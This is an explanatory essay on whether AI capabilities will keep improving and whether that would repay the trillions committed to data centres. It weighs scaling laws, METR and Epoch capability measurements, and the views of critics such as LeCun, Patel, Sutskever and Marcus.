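# Can continued AI progress be assumed, and who must prove it when investment depends on it?

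## What the investment assumes, and the terms of the dispute

AI companies and their suppliers are building data centres, the warehouses of specialised chips that train and run AI models, because they expect the models to keep getting more capable. Researchers disagree about whether that will happen and what it would take, and investors disagree about whether it would be profitable. The companies have to order chips and sign leases years ahead, so they cannot wait for these disagreements to be settled.

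### The size of the commitment

The largest spenders are Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. As of 30 October 2026, their guidance for that year's capital spending (money for buildings and equipment that last for years) totaled $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. In the third quarter alone they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, put the year's total at nearly three times the level of two years earlier. *The Scaling Bet*, an unsigned 2026 overview of the dispute, puts the AI share of this spending at roughly three-quarters, which would be around $550 billion at current guidance.

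The usual figure for data centre spending to 2028 is Morgan Stanley's estimate of $2.9 trillion, which Milmo reported in The Guardian in January 2026 (*‘We could hit a wall’*). The estimate predates that year's increases in guidance and may well be too low.

Companies have also committed to large payments that they have not yet made. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, relayed a Bloomberg tally of 30 October covering these commitments at Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. About $1.3 trillion is for future leases, some of them running for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. The tally is somewhat imprecise because each company reports these figures differently and some of the money goes to things like content deals.

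Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had to publish its commitments when it filed to sell shares to the public. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, calculated a total of $542–567 billion from the filing of 26 October 2026. This combines $417 billion of computing deals with $125–150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. It leaves out the $125.2 billion of rent that Forlini also reports for Anthropic's own data centres. A fuller total of $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments appeared in early November, and it excludes a further $150–175 billion of estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion in an amendment of 10 November. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after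 30 September 2026 and about half before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest spread from 2031 to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Some of the money may never come due, because $213.8 billion of the commitments depends on conditions or carries a right to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

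Adding these totals together could count some spending twice. Anthropic rents much of its computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a chip that Google buys this year can appear in both Google's capital spending and Anthropic's commitments.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who defend the spending, and people who attack it, often move between three different claims:

1. **Improvement.** The capabilities of AI systems, meaning what the systems can do as measured by tests or by real work completed, will keep rising.
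2. **Methods.** The methods that developers use today are enough to raise them.
3. **Repayment.** The improvement will earn back the money.

Improvement can be true while Methods is false. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, takes roughly this view. *The Scaling Bet* reports that he considers training on internet text exhausted, because the public internet is finite, and expects progress to continue with different methods. Improvement can also fail while Methods is true. Suppose today's methods would keep working with more chips, but lenders stop financing them in 2027. Capabilities would then level off because developers couldn't get the chips.

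Repayment can fail even if the other two assumptions hold. Some of Anthropic's agreements may require payment even for capacity it does not use, as EconoTimes notes. If the models improve on schedule but customers arrive three years late, those payments will still be due on schedule. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described this risk and said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its expectations, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. Revenue can also grow without producing a profit. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion from $11.6 billion the quarter before, but the company returned to an operating loss, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Four quarters at that rate would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the commitments falling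 due within the year. However, one quarter is weak evidence about obligations that run to 2045, and revenue is growing fast.

People most often overlook the last combination, in which capabilities stop rising but some of the spending still pays off. This could happen if businesses have barely begun to use the AI that exists. The technology analyst Benedict Evans told Milmo that generative AI matters a great deal whether or not artificial general intelligence (AGI) ever arrives, and pointed to advertising, search and software. AGI means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, says by contrast that only AGI will justify the investments now proposed for the coming decade.

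Evans and Cahn disagree about whether Repayment requires a great deal of Improvement, and they could do so while agreeing about the technology. Any argument from one of the three claims to another needs a premise linking them, and that premise usually goes unstated. Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who founded modern AI, told Milmo that a stall (a period of years in which the best systems improve little despite continued spending) is unlikely but a clear possibility. He said it could bring a financial crash, because many investors expect advances to continue at about the current pace. So he thinks Improvement is the more likely outcome but that investors are still exposed.

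### How developers make a model and improve it

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one).

**Pretraining** sets most of those numbers. The developer runs very large amounts of text and other data through the network. At each position, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program compares them with the token that actually follows. It then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right token more likely. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already includes the correct next token. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of programming, because all of these help with prediction. The resulting network is good at continuing text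 but much less good at completing tasks, so developers usually train it further on example answers and human ratings to make it follow instructions.

**Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards** requires tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with tests. The model makes many attempts at each task, and the program marks them. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed ones less likely. The developer doesn't need to supply worked solutions, and the model can find approaches that nobody wrote down.

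**Longer reasoning at the time of use** means the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It can try an approach, find an error and start again. Each step uses compute (the amount of computation that goes into training or running a model) on the individual question and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has argued since September 2024 that this gives developers a second way, besides training, to turn compute into capability. The two are connected in practice, because reinforcement learning during training is a large part of what makes the extra steps useful.

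"Current methods" here means these three, applied to large neural networks. The case for enlarging the networks began with scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's prediction error and its size, data and compute. Each time a developer multiplies these inputs by a fixed factor, the part of the error that training can remove shrinks by about the same percentage, so equal improvements cost more and more money. Amodei co-wrote the 2020 OpenAI paper that established this pattern for language models. But the pattern concerns error in predicting text, and showing which tasks a model with a given error can do takes separate evidence.

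Developers can also get more capability from the same compute, or the same capability from less, by improving their methods, for instance with cleaner training data or a more efficient network design. This is called algorithmic progress. It makes an investor's chips more productive, but it also lets a competitor with fewer chips catch up.

The line between a refinement of this sort and a new discovery is not always clear. Most of today's language models rely on attention, a mechanism that compares each new token with every earlier one. Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University works on state-space models, which instead keep a running summary of fixed size. *The Scaling Bet* counts seven developers that now ship hybrids of the two designs. Developers still pretrain these hybrids to predict the next token, so the hybrids are refinements. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to found a company, wants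 to drop next-token prediction and train systems to predict future states of the world in a representation they learn themselves. If that approach overtook language models, it would clearly be a new discovery.

The line also needs a date, because if every breakthrough becomes a "current method" once the laboratories adopt it, Methods can never turn out false and claims very little. A sceptic who said in early 2024 that larger pretraining runs would not be enough, and that something else had to come, could fairly cite the reasoning models that followed, but a defender of scaling could cite the same models as more of the same. "Current" therefore has to mean current in 2026. On that reading, *The Scaling Bet* supports Improvement and rejects Methods. It predicts continued progress, "not because today's recipe will keep working" but because the large developers keep absorbing other people's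 ideas.

### Two measures of capability

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The researchers collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take a person about a second, and the longest take around 30 hours. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. They then gave the same tasks to AI agents, which are models with software that lets them run commands. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve of the chance of success against the human time and found the task length at which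 the curve crosses 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, that was about 50 minutes.

A model with a 50-minute horizon fails half the time on tasks that take people 50 minutes; the horizon does not measure how long the model itself works. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were roughly one-fifth as long. Human completion times also vary. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A single horizon is therefore a rough figure, though comparisons between models on the same tasks are more reliable.

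The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model *m* a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and suppose that

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α_b* (*C_m* − *D_b*))

where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope governs how sharply scores rise around that point. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the real results, in this case 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

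The method is useful because the same gap in capability can produce different gaps in score, depending on the benchmark. The fit gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high setting 2.65, a difference of 1.05. On WinoGrande, an easy benchmark that the researchers fixed at difficulty 0 and slope 1, the formula predicts 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On a benchmark of difficulty 2 with the same slope, it predicts 40% and 66%. The predicted gain is smaller on WinoGrande because GPT-4's score leaves little room for improvement. The method can also compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, by using models that took several benchmarks to link them. Epoch's published index uses this approach with newer data and a different numerical scale.

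The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and one model can't be called twice as capable as another. The method also assumes that one number can represent everything a model does, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false but assume for simplicity. In their data, several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The method's scores still track METR's time horizons closely, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). That agreement is somewhat less reassuring than it looks, because both measures rely heavily on tasks that a program can grade and could miss the same things.

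### The positions, and the duty to supply evidence

The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence for a claim. If the party with that duty fails to meet it, nobody may rely on the claim, even if it has not been disproved.

There are three main views of what the evidence supports. Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, believe current methods will keep producing more capable models as developers add compute. LeCun, reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton, and François Chollet, who designed a well-known test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, believe for different reasons that the most important gains will require something other than larger versions of today's language models. A third group believes existing models are enough to transform a good deal of business whether or not progress continues, and Evans comes close to this view.

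The first two camps disagree about Methods, but many people in both accept Improvement. The view that existing models are enough mainly concerns Repayment and is compatible with either of the others. People who believe in new discoveries need not oppose data centres. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, compares enlarging present systems to "trying to reach the moon by building taller ladders". But *The Scaling Bet* reports that Sutton and Gu want large amounts of compute for their own approaches, so a discovery that proved them right might still run on the chips that companies are buying now.

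## The case that current methods will keep delivering

Since 2022, critics of current methods have repeatedly predicted that progress was about to stop, and the models have kept improving. Defenders of these methods infer from this record that more compute and more training of the same kinds will keep producing better models. They add that anyone who expects a stall soon should be able to name the mechanism that will cause it, and that nobody has shown one.

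One of these episodes came in late 2025. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that most people that October found AI agents too unreliable to use. A common view in the industry was that agents couldn't do significant jobs until they became 100 times more reliable or gained something like continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop". Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.5, and programmers found that they could leave it to finish substantial projects alone. Two months after his remark, Karpathy tried some newer agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Wiblin knows of no progress in that time on continual learning or the other supposed requirements. The best explanation he has found is that developers used more data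 and compute, and that the chance of a mistake at each step fell until delegating a well-specified task became quicker than doing it.

Wiblin also describes how, in May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used ordinary written reasoning and no mathematical software. It listed the possible ways to disprove the conjecture and tried them in turn until one succeeded. Some critics had thought language models could only recombine what was in their training data. They could still call this proof a recombination, because all its ingredients were already in the mathematical literature, but mathematicians had not found it.

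These cases show that critics misjudged what coding and mathematics required. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of work, where continual learning may matter more.

### What the scaling laws predict

The defenders' quantitative argument starts from the scaling laws. A common way to write the law for compute is

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−α)

- **C** is the compute that the developer spends on training.
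- **L(C)** is the prediction error of the resulting model. It is lower when the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next.
- **L∞** is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable, and no amount of training would let a model know for certain how a stranger will finish a sentence.
- **a** is a positive constant that sets the size of the remaining error, which training can remove.
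- **α** is a positive number that sets how quickly that reducible error falls as compute grows.

Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error, aC^(−α), by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. A second tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left, which leaves 79% of the original. Halving the reducible error would take about a million times the compute. The total error falls by a smaller percentage because part of it is irreducible. If it starts at 2.0 and 1.5 of that is irreducible, ten times the compute lowers it to about 1.95.

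A critic can fairly call this a terrible rate of return. Defenders are encouraged because the curve has no point at which improvement stops, and because a developer can fit it to small training runs to estimate what a large one will achieve. But the formula summarizes past measurements. No accepted theory guarantees it will hold at larger scales, and it applies only if developers can find enough good data to go with the extra compute.

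### How small gains could add up

An improvement that is hard to notice on short questions can greatly raise a model's chance of finishing a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any failed step ruins it, and failures are independent. A model that succeeds at 99% of steps will finish the task about 37% of the time (0.99^100), while one that succeeds at 99.9% will finish it about 90% of the time. On a quiz of one-step questions, their scores would differ by less than one percentage point.

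Under the same assumptions, the first model would complete a task of about 69 steps half the time, and the second a task of about 693 steps. Halving the failure rate roughly doubles this length, so if developers cut the failure rate by a constant percentage each month, the time horizon would grow exponentially.

However, this calculation fits the scaling law less neatly than defenders sometimes imply. Suppose the failure rate per step fell in proportion to the reducible prediction error. With α at 0.05, ten times the compute would then lengthen the tasks a model can complete by only about 12%. Measured horizons have grown far faster, so either failure rates fall much faster than prediction error, or something other than pretraining is responsible for most of the gain. Reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate because it rewards success at the whole task. The case for current methods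 therefore has to rest on all of them together, and showing only that pretraining gives diminishing returns does not refute it.

Assuming that failures are independent is also a simplification. An agent can notice a mistake and correct it, which makes long tasks easier than the calculation implies. But some failures come from a missing ability. According to a METR rule of thumb that Wiblin reports, when a model succeeds half the time overall on a set of tasks, it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. If failures were independent, every task of the same length would have about the same odds of success. The model's 80% horizon would also be about a third as long as its 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues found about a fifth. More attempts help with the tasks a model sometimes completes, but not with those it never completes.

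### The measured trend

Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in March 2025 and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Wiblin says that growth sped up in mid-2024 and that the horizon has doubled about every four months since then. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 a year at the slower pace and by a factor of eight at the faster one.

The test soon became too easy for the models. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new estimates mostly fell within the earlier margins of error. By March the suite was again nearly too easy. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.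 In January she had predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of around 40 hours. She had based this on Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours, and within two months she thought the forecast much too conservative.

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is about 40 hours, so the models reached Cotra's 80th percentile before the year ended. At this pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year.

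In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's time horizons with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. METR averages the times of only the people who succeed. Counting the failures raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all the tasks equally moves every model's horizon by the same factor and doesn't change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would distort the growth rate. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, for example, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short and the measured growth too slow. ErnestScribbler could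 not test for this without more data from METR.

The change from seven months to about four is therefore probably real. The difference between 4 and 3.6 is too small to conclude much from, especially since METR changed the tasks. All these figures cover mostly software work with clear goals, and METR found in the same update that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change of pace on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a single straight line to a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. They checked how well each curve predicted the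 next six months, then added the next data point and repeated the test. Testing on later data matters because a flexible curve can match past results closely and still forecast badly.

On the first three measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted better than a single line. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves also predicted well, so the data in April 2026 were not enough to tell whether progress had settled at a faster pace or was still speeding up.

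Epoch AI found no acceleration on the WeirdML index, where a single line fit the data best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. Epoch AI says this may explain the result, but also notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that did show acceleration draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and developers have concentrated their training.

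The most relevant evidence on whether current methods are enough begins in September 2024, when reasoning models appeared, because progress before then came from an earlier set of methods. There are about two years of this evidence, and all of it is favourable on the measures closest to what developers train for.

The faster pace may also have a temporary cause, which would give critics the mechanism that defenders ask them for. Reinforcement learning began as a small share of training compute, so developers could multiply it many times without greatly increasing total compute. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as total compute, which is also limited. If this is the main reason for the speed-up, the doubling time should eventually lengthen again, perhaps back towards seven months. METR's November figure shows no such lengthening so far.

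### The jump with Claude Mythos

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its Claude models had risen steadily for two years. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview jumped ahead of that trend, making about six months of progress in three months, by Wiblin's account. Anthropic kept improving the model and announced its successor two months later as Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Over those two months, progress on the index appeared to return to its earlier pace, even though Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos in their research.

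Wiblin thinks the jump came from a larger pretraining run. Anthropic seems to have trained Mythos from scratch as its biggest model yet, with a rumoured five times as many parameters as the then-current Opus models. A larger network would bring a single jump, after which progress would continue at the usual rate until the company trained a still larger one. He expects developers to do this every year or two as they obtain more chips. If he is right, enlarging pretraining still works, contrary to the view that it is exhausted, and investors should expect uneven progress with a big expense before each jump. But Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size, and Wiblin acknowledges that two data points two months apart are not enough to settle the matter.

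Later evidence suggests that the return to the earlier pace did not last, or was never quite real. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data that Anthropic opened to outside researchers. They estimated that progress on Anthropic's index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but its unreleased models score too high for that. METR estimates that progress in capabilities generally has sped up by a factor of about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3.

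A larger pretraining run may still explain the original jump, but something else has probably kept the pace up since. METR believes AI systems doing AI research probably account for most of the acceleration. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment, takes it to mean that AI is the large majority of the reason the faster pace has continued (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

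The assessment is stronger evidence that capabilities will keep rising than that current methods will keep delivering. AI systems that speed up research might be refining pretraining and reinforcement learning or helping to find a method different from both, and the assessment's public version doesn't make clear which.

### Does better prediction mean more useful ability?

A model can get better at predicting text without becoming more useful. Some of the reducible error is in details such as which of two synonyms a writer will choose, and nobody will pay for a model because it guesses these correctly slightly more often.

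Defenders can reply that researchers can measure usefulness more directly than by inferring it from prediction error. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people spent eight hours making a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The random assignment makes it less likely that differences between participants explain the gain. But the experiment covered only one task with an easily measured result, and the gain might be smaller on others.

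OpenAI's GDPval test covers more ground, with well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions, designed by people with at least 14 years of experience. Wiblin reports that the best models beat the human answer about 40% of the time in September 2025, and that by July 2026 the human answer beat Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. AI graders made the later judgments, and human graders might be less generous. Still, less than a year earlier, AI graders had preferred the human answers, so the models had almost certainly improved.

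Complete pieces of real work are harder for models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The writer Ramez Naam challenges the trend most directly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. He compared the length of task that models completed there, at an 80% success rate, with the length that forecasters infer from benchmark scores. The inferred lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

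The defenders could still be right despite a gap of that size. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about a year and a half. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a growth rate. If the difference persists, though, the delay will grow every year, and investors who use the benchmark trend to predict when revenue will arrive will expect it too soon.

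## The case that further gains need new discoveries

Most researchers who doubt current methods accept that the models are getting better, especially at programming and mathematics. But they think more compute and more of the same kinds of training won't be enough to reach human-level intelligence, and they disagree about what else is needed.

### Will progress stop, or will it fall short?

The strong claim is that capabilities will stop rising until someone makes a new discovery. A weaker claim is that they will keep rising but won't reach AGI without one. Two more years of steady progress would refute the strong claim but not the weaker one. An investor who needs only better coding tools has to worry about the strong claim, while one who agrees with Cahn that only AGI will justify the spending has to worry about both.

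Hardly any prominent sceptic makes the strong claim outright. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has come closest. His March 2022 article was called "Deep learning is hitting a wall". In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, published in February 2025, Marcus (2025) wrote that AI companies were making mild improvements without solving the core problems. By 13 November 2026 he was more guarded. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) allows that the models may be improving but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. He has warned of poor returns since 2023, and this claim about Repayment is much easier to defend than the claim that deep learning is hitting a wall.

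The others make the weaker claim. LeCun says language models are useful and have a market, but that they will "absolutely" not lead to human-level intelligence. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expected in December 2025 that AGI would arrive within a decade or two. Sutskever has said that the present approach will go some distance and then peter out, and that systems will continue to improve without becoming what he is looking for. Bader also makes an argument about AGI and does not predict that progress will stop.

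In *A Bear Case*, published in March 2025, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, took a position between the two claims. He expected pretraining to keep producing gains, but with steeply diminishing returns and less and less connection to general intelligence.

### Predicting text and predicting the world

LeCun argues that to act sensibly, a system has to predict what its action will do. It needs a world model, which takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state, as he explained in a lecture covered by Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). A system with a good world model can plan by imagining several courses of action, predicting where each one leads and choosing the best. In an interview published in Annelies Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, LeCun said that language models can't do this.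 In his view, having them write out intermediate steps is a very inefficient substitute. Gamble's investment firm backs LeCun's company, AMI Labs.

LeCun says he tried for about ten years to build a world model by training a network on video, the way developers train language models on text, and essentially failed. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is limited, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. LeCun gives the example of a pen balanced on end. Anyone can predict that it will fall, but not in which direction, and a network that has to predict every pixel uses its capacity on details that are impossible to know.

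His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One part of the network turns a scene into a list of numbers, called a representation. Another part predicts the representation of what comes next, and training reduces the difference between this prediction and the representation of what actually happens. The network can therefore leave out whatever it can't predict, such as the direction the pen falls. Developers must also stop it from leaving out everything, since a network that gave every scene the same representation would always predict perfectly and learn nothing.

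LeCun also argues that text contains too little information. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Each eye sends signals to the brain along roughly a million nerve fibres, at about one byte per second per fibre. Together, the two eyes have sent around 10^14 bytes, about as much as all the text used to pretrain a large language model. A person would need some 400,000 years to read that much text.

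This comparison is weaker than it sounds. What a child sees is nearly identical from one moment to the next, so most of those bytes repeat earlier ones, while a written explanation conveys a lot in a few words. Children who are born blind also learn to reason. They still have touch, sound and the ability to act, and LeCun's argument may depend on those instead, but then the count of visual bytes adds little support to it.

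The idea that learned world models help with planning has better support. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) cites MuZero, which learned the dynamics of Go and Atari games for itself and played them well, and the Dreamer systems, which plan by imagining sequences of events. The paper also says that language models have only marginally improved robotics, autonomous driving and surgical decision support. But games have clear rules and scores, so success there doesn't show that the same approach would work in a hospital.

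LeCun's claim that language models lack world models is less certain. A network might develop some internal model of the world because doing so helps it predict text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the question contested and reviews evidence on both sides.

LeCun's position has not softened since mid-2026. At a conference in July, he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video and industrial sensor readings, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. He also said that AMI Labs' models can already flag physically impossible events in video. In Seoul in October, he said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand the physical world. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*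 (2026), which relayed the Korea Herald's report.

Investors have given AMI Labs about $1 billion to pursue this, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). But in the April lecture LeCun said that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. Even if he is right about language models, his approach may not replace them while the chips companies are buying now are still in use.

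### Learning on the job

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. If a user corrects it, the model won't have the correction in later conversations unless a program saves it as a note. Patel thinks this is the main obstacle between current models and AGI. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he recalls a dinner where a biologist said part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a standard image classification problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel argues that nobody will build a training pipeline for how one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task, and that people are valuable because they pick up hundreds of such tasks from a little feedback.

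Patel also points out that AI companies pay suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn to navigate a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. If models will soon learn such skills at work, he argues, most of this effort is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close.

The inference is not very strong. A company might pay for Excel practice because it brings in revenue this year, whatever the company expects to happen in three years. Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once during training, but says people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one employer. One reader of his essay replied that models might learn to take notes good enough to manage in an unfamiliar job. The reader also suggested that thousands of copies could pool their experience and learn a job faster than a person, even if each copy learned slowly.

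Patel also objects to extrapolating from reinforcement learning. He says that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards has no well-fitted public trend, whereas pretraining has a clean published scaling law. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that total reinforcement learning compute would have to grow about a million times to give a gain comparable to one GPT generation. Progress since then makes that estimate hard to use as a forecast. METR's time horizons kept doubling about every four months in 2026, and developers can't have multiplied their compute by anything like a million in that time. Either reinforcement learning was more productive than Ord's estimate implied, or other improvements contributed more of the gains.

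Sutskever's view is close to Patel's. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to turn money into better models. He thinks the field is now returning to an age of research, this time with big computers, because the supply of text is running out and compute is already vast.

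The problem he most wants research to solve is that models generalise much worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who becomes excellent after 10,000 hours of practice and one who does well after only 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He said current models are like the first student, only more so, because developers train them on enormous numbers of similar problems. This would explain how a model can do very well on a test and then disappoint in practical use.

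His company, Safe Superintelligence, has published little about its methods, and news since mid-2026 has been about its money, chips and a product. It got access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), so his age of research evidently still needs large computers. By late August it had raised $7 billion and was close to launching a product, which was expected to be a language model, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). The company intends it to overcome existing models' memory limits and adapt to each user in real time, according to Assaf Gilad (2026), in *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*. That sounds a lot like the missing piece Patel describes, but a product plan doesn't show that the company has found it.

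### Unreliable reasoning and hybrid systems

Marcus thinks the basic defect of language models is unreliability. They produce what is probable given their training, and he argues that no amount of scaling will stop them from inventing facts or making absurd errors of reasoning. In February 2025 he pointed to Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI had trained with 15 times the compute of its predecessor. When he used it, the model invented a significant earthquake in Billings, Montana, and it could not label the basic parts of a bicycle.

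Marcus's proposed remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs that follow explicit rules. A neural network is good at recognising patterns and guessing what might work. A symbolic program, such as a calculator or a proof checker, gives the same correct result every time. A hybrid can use the neural network to propose an answer and the symbolic program to check or execute it. In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, Marcus also says the field should pursue world models and an understanding of cause and effect.

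Some small experiments support the idea. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program without any neural network to solve puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a successor to Chollet's test. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the previous year's best purely neural contest entry, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which they report was better than either part alone. But two systems that make different mistakes often do better together, whatever they are made of, and the contest limits how much computing an entry can use. The result is therefore weak evidence about what the largest models need.

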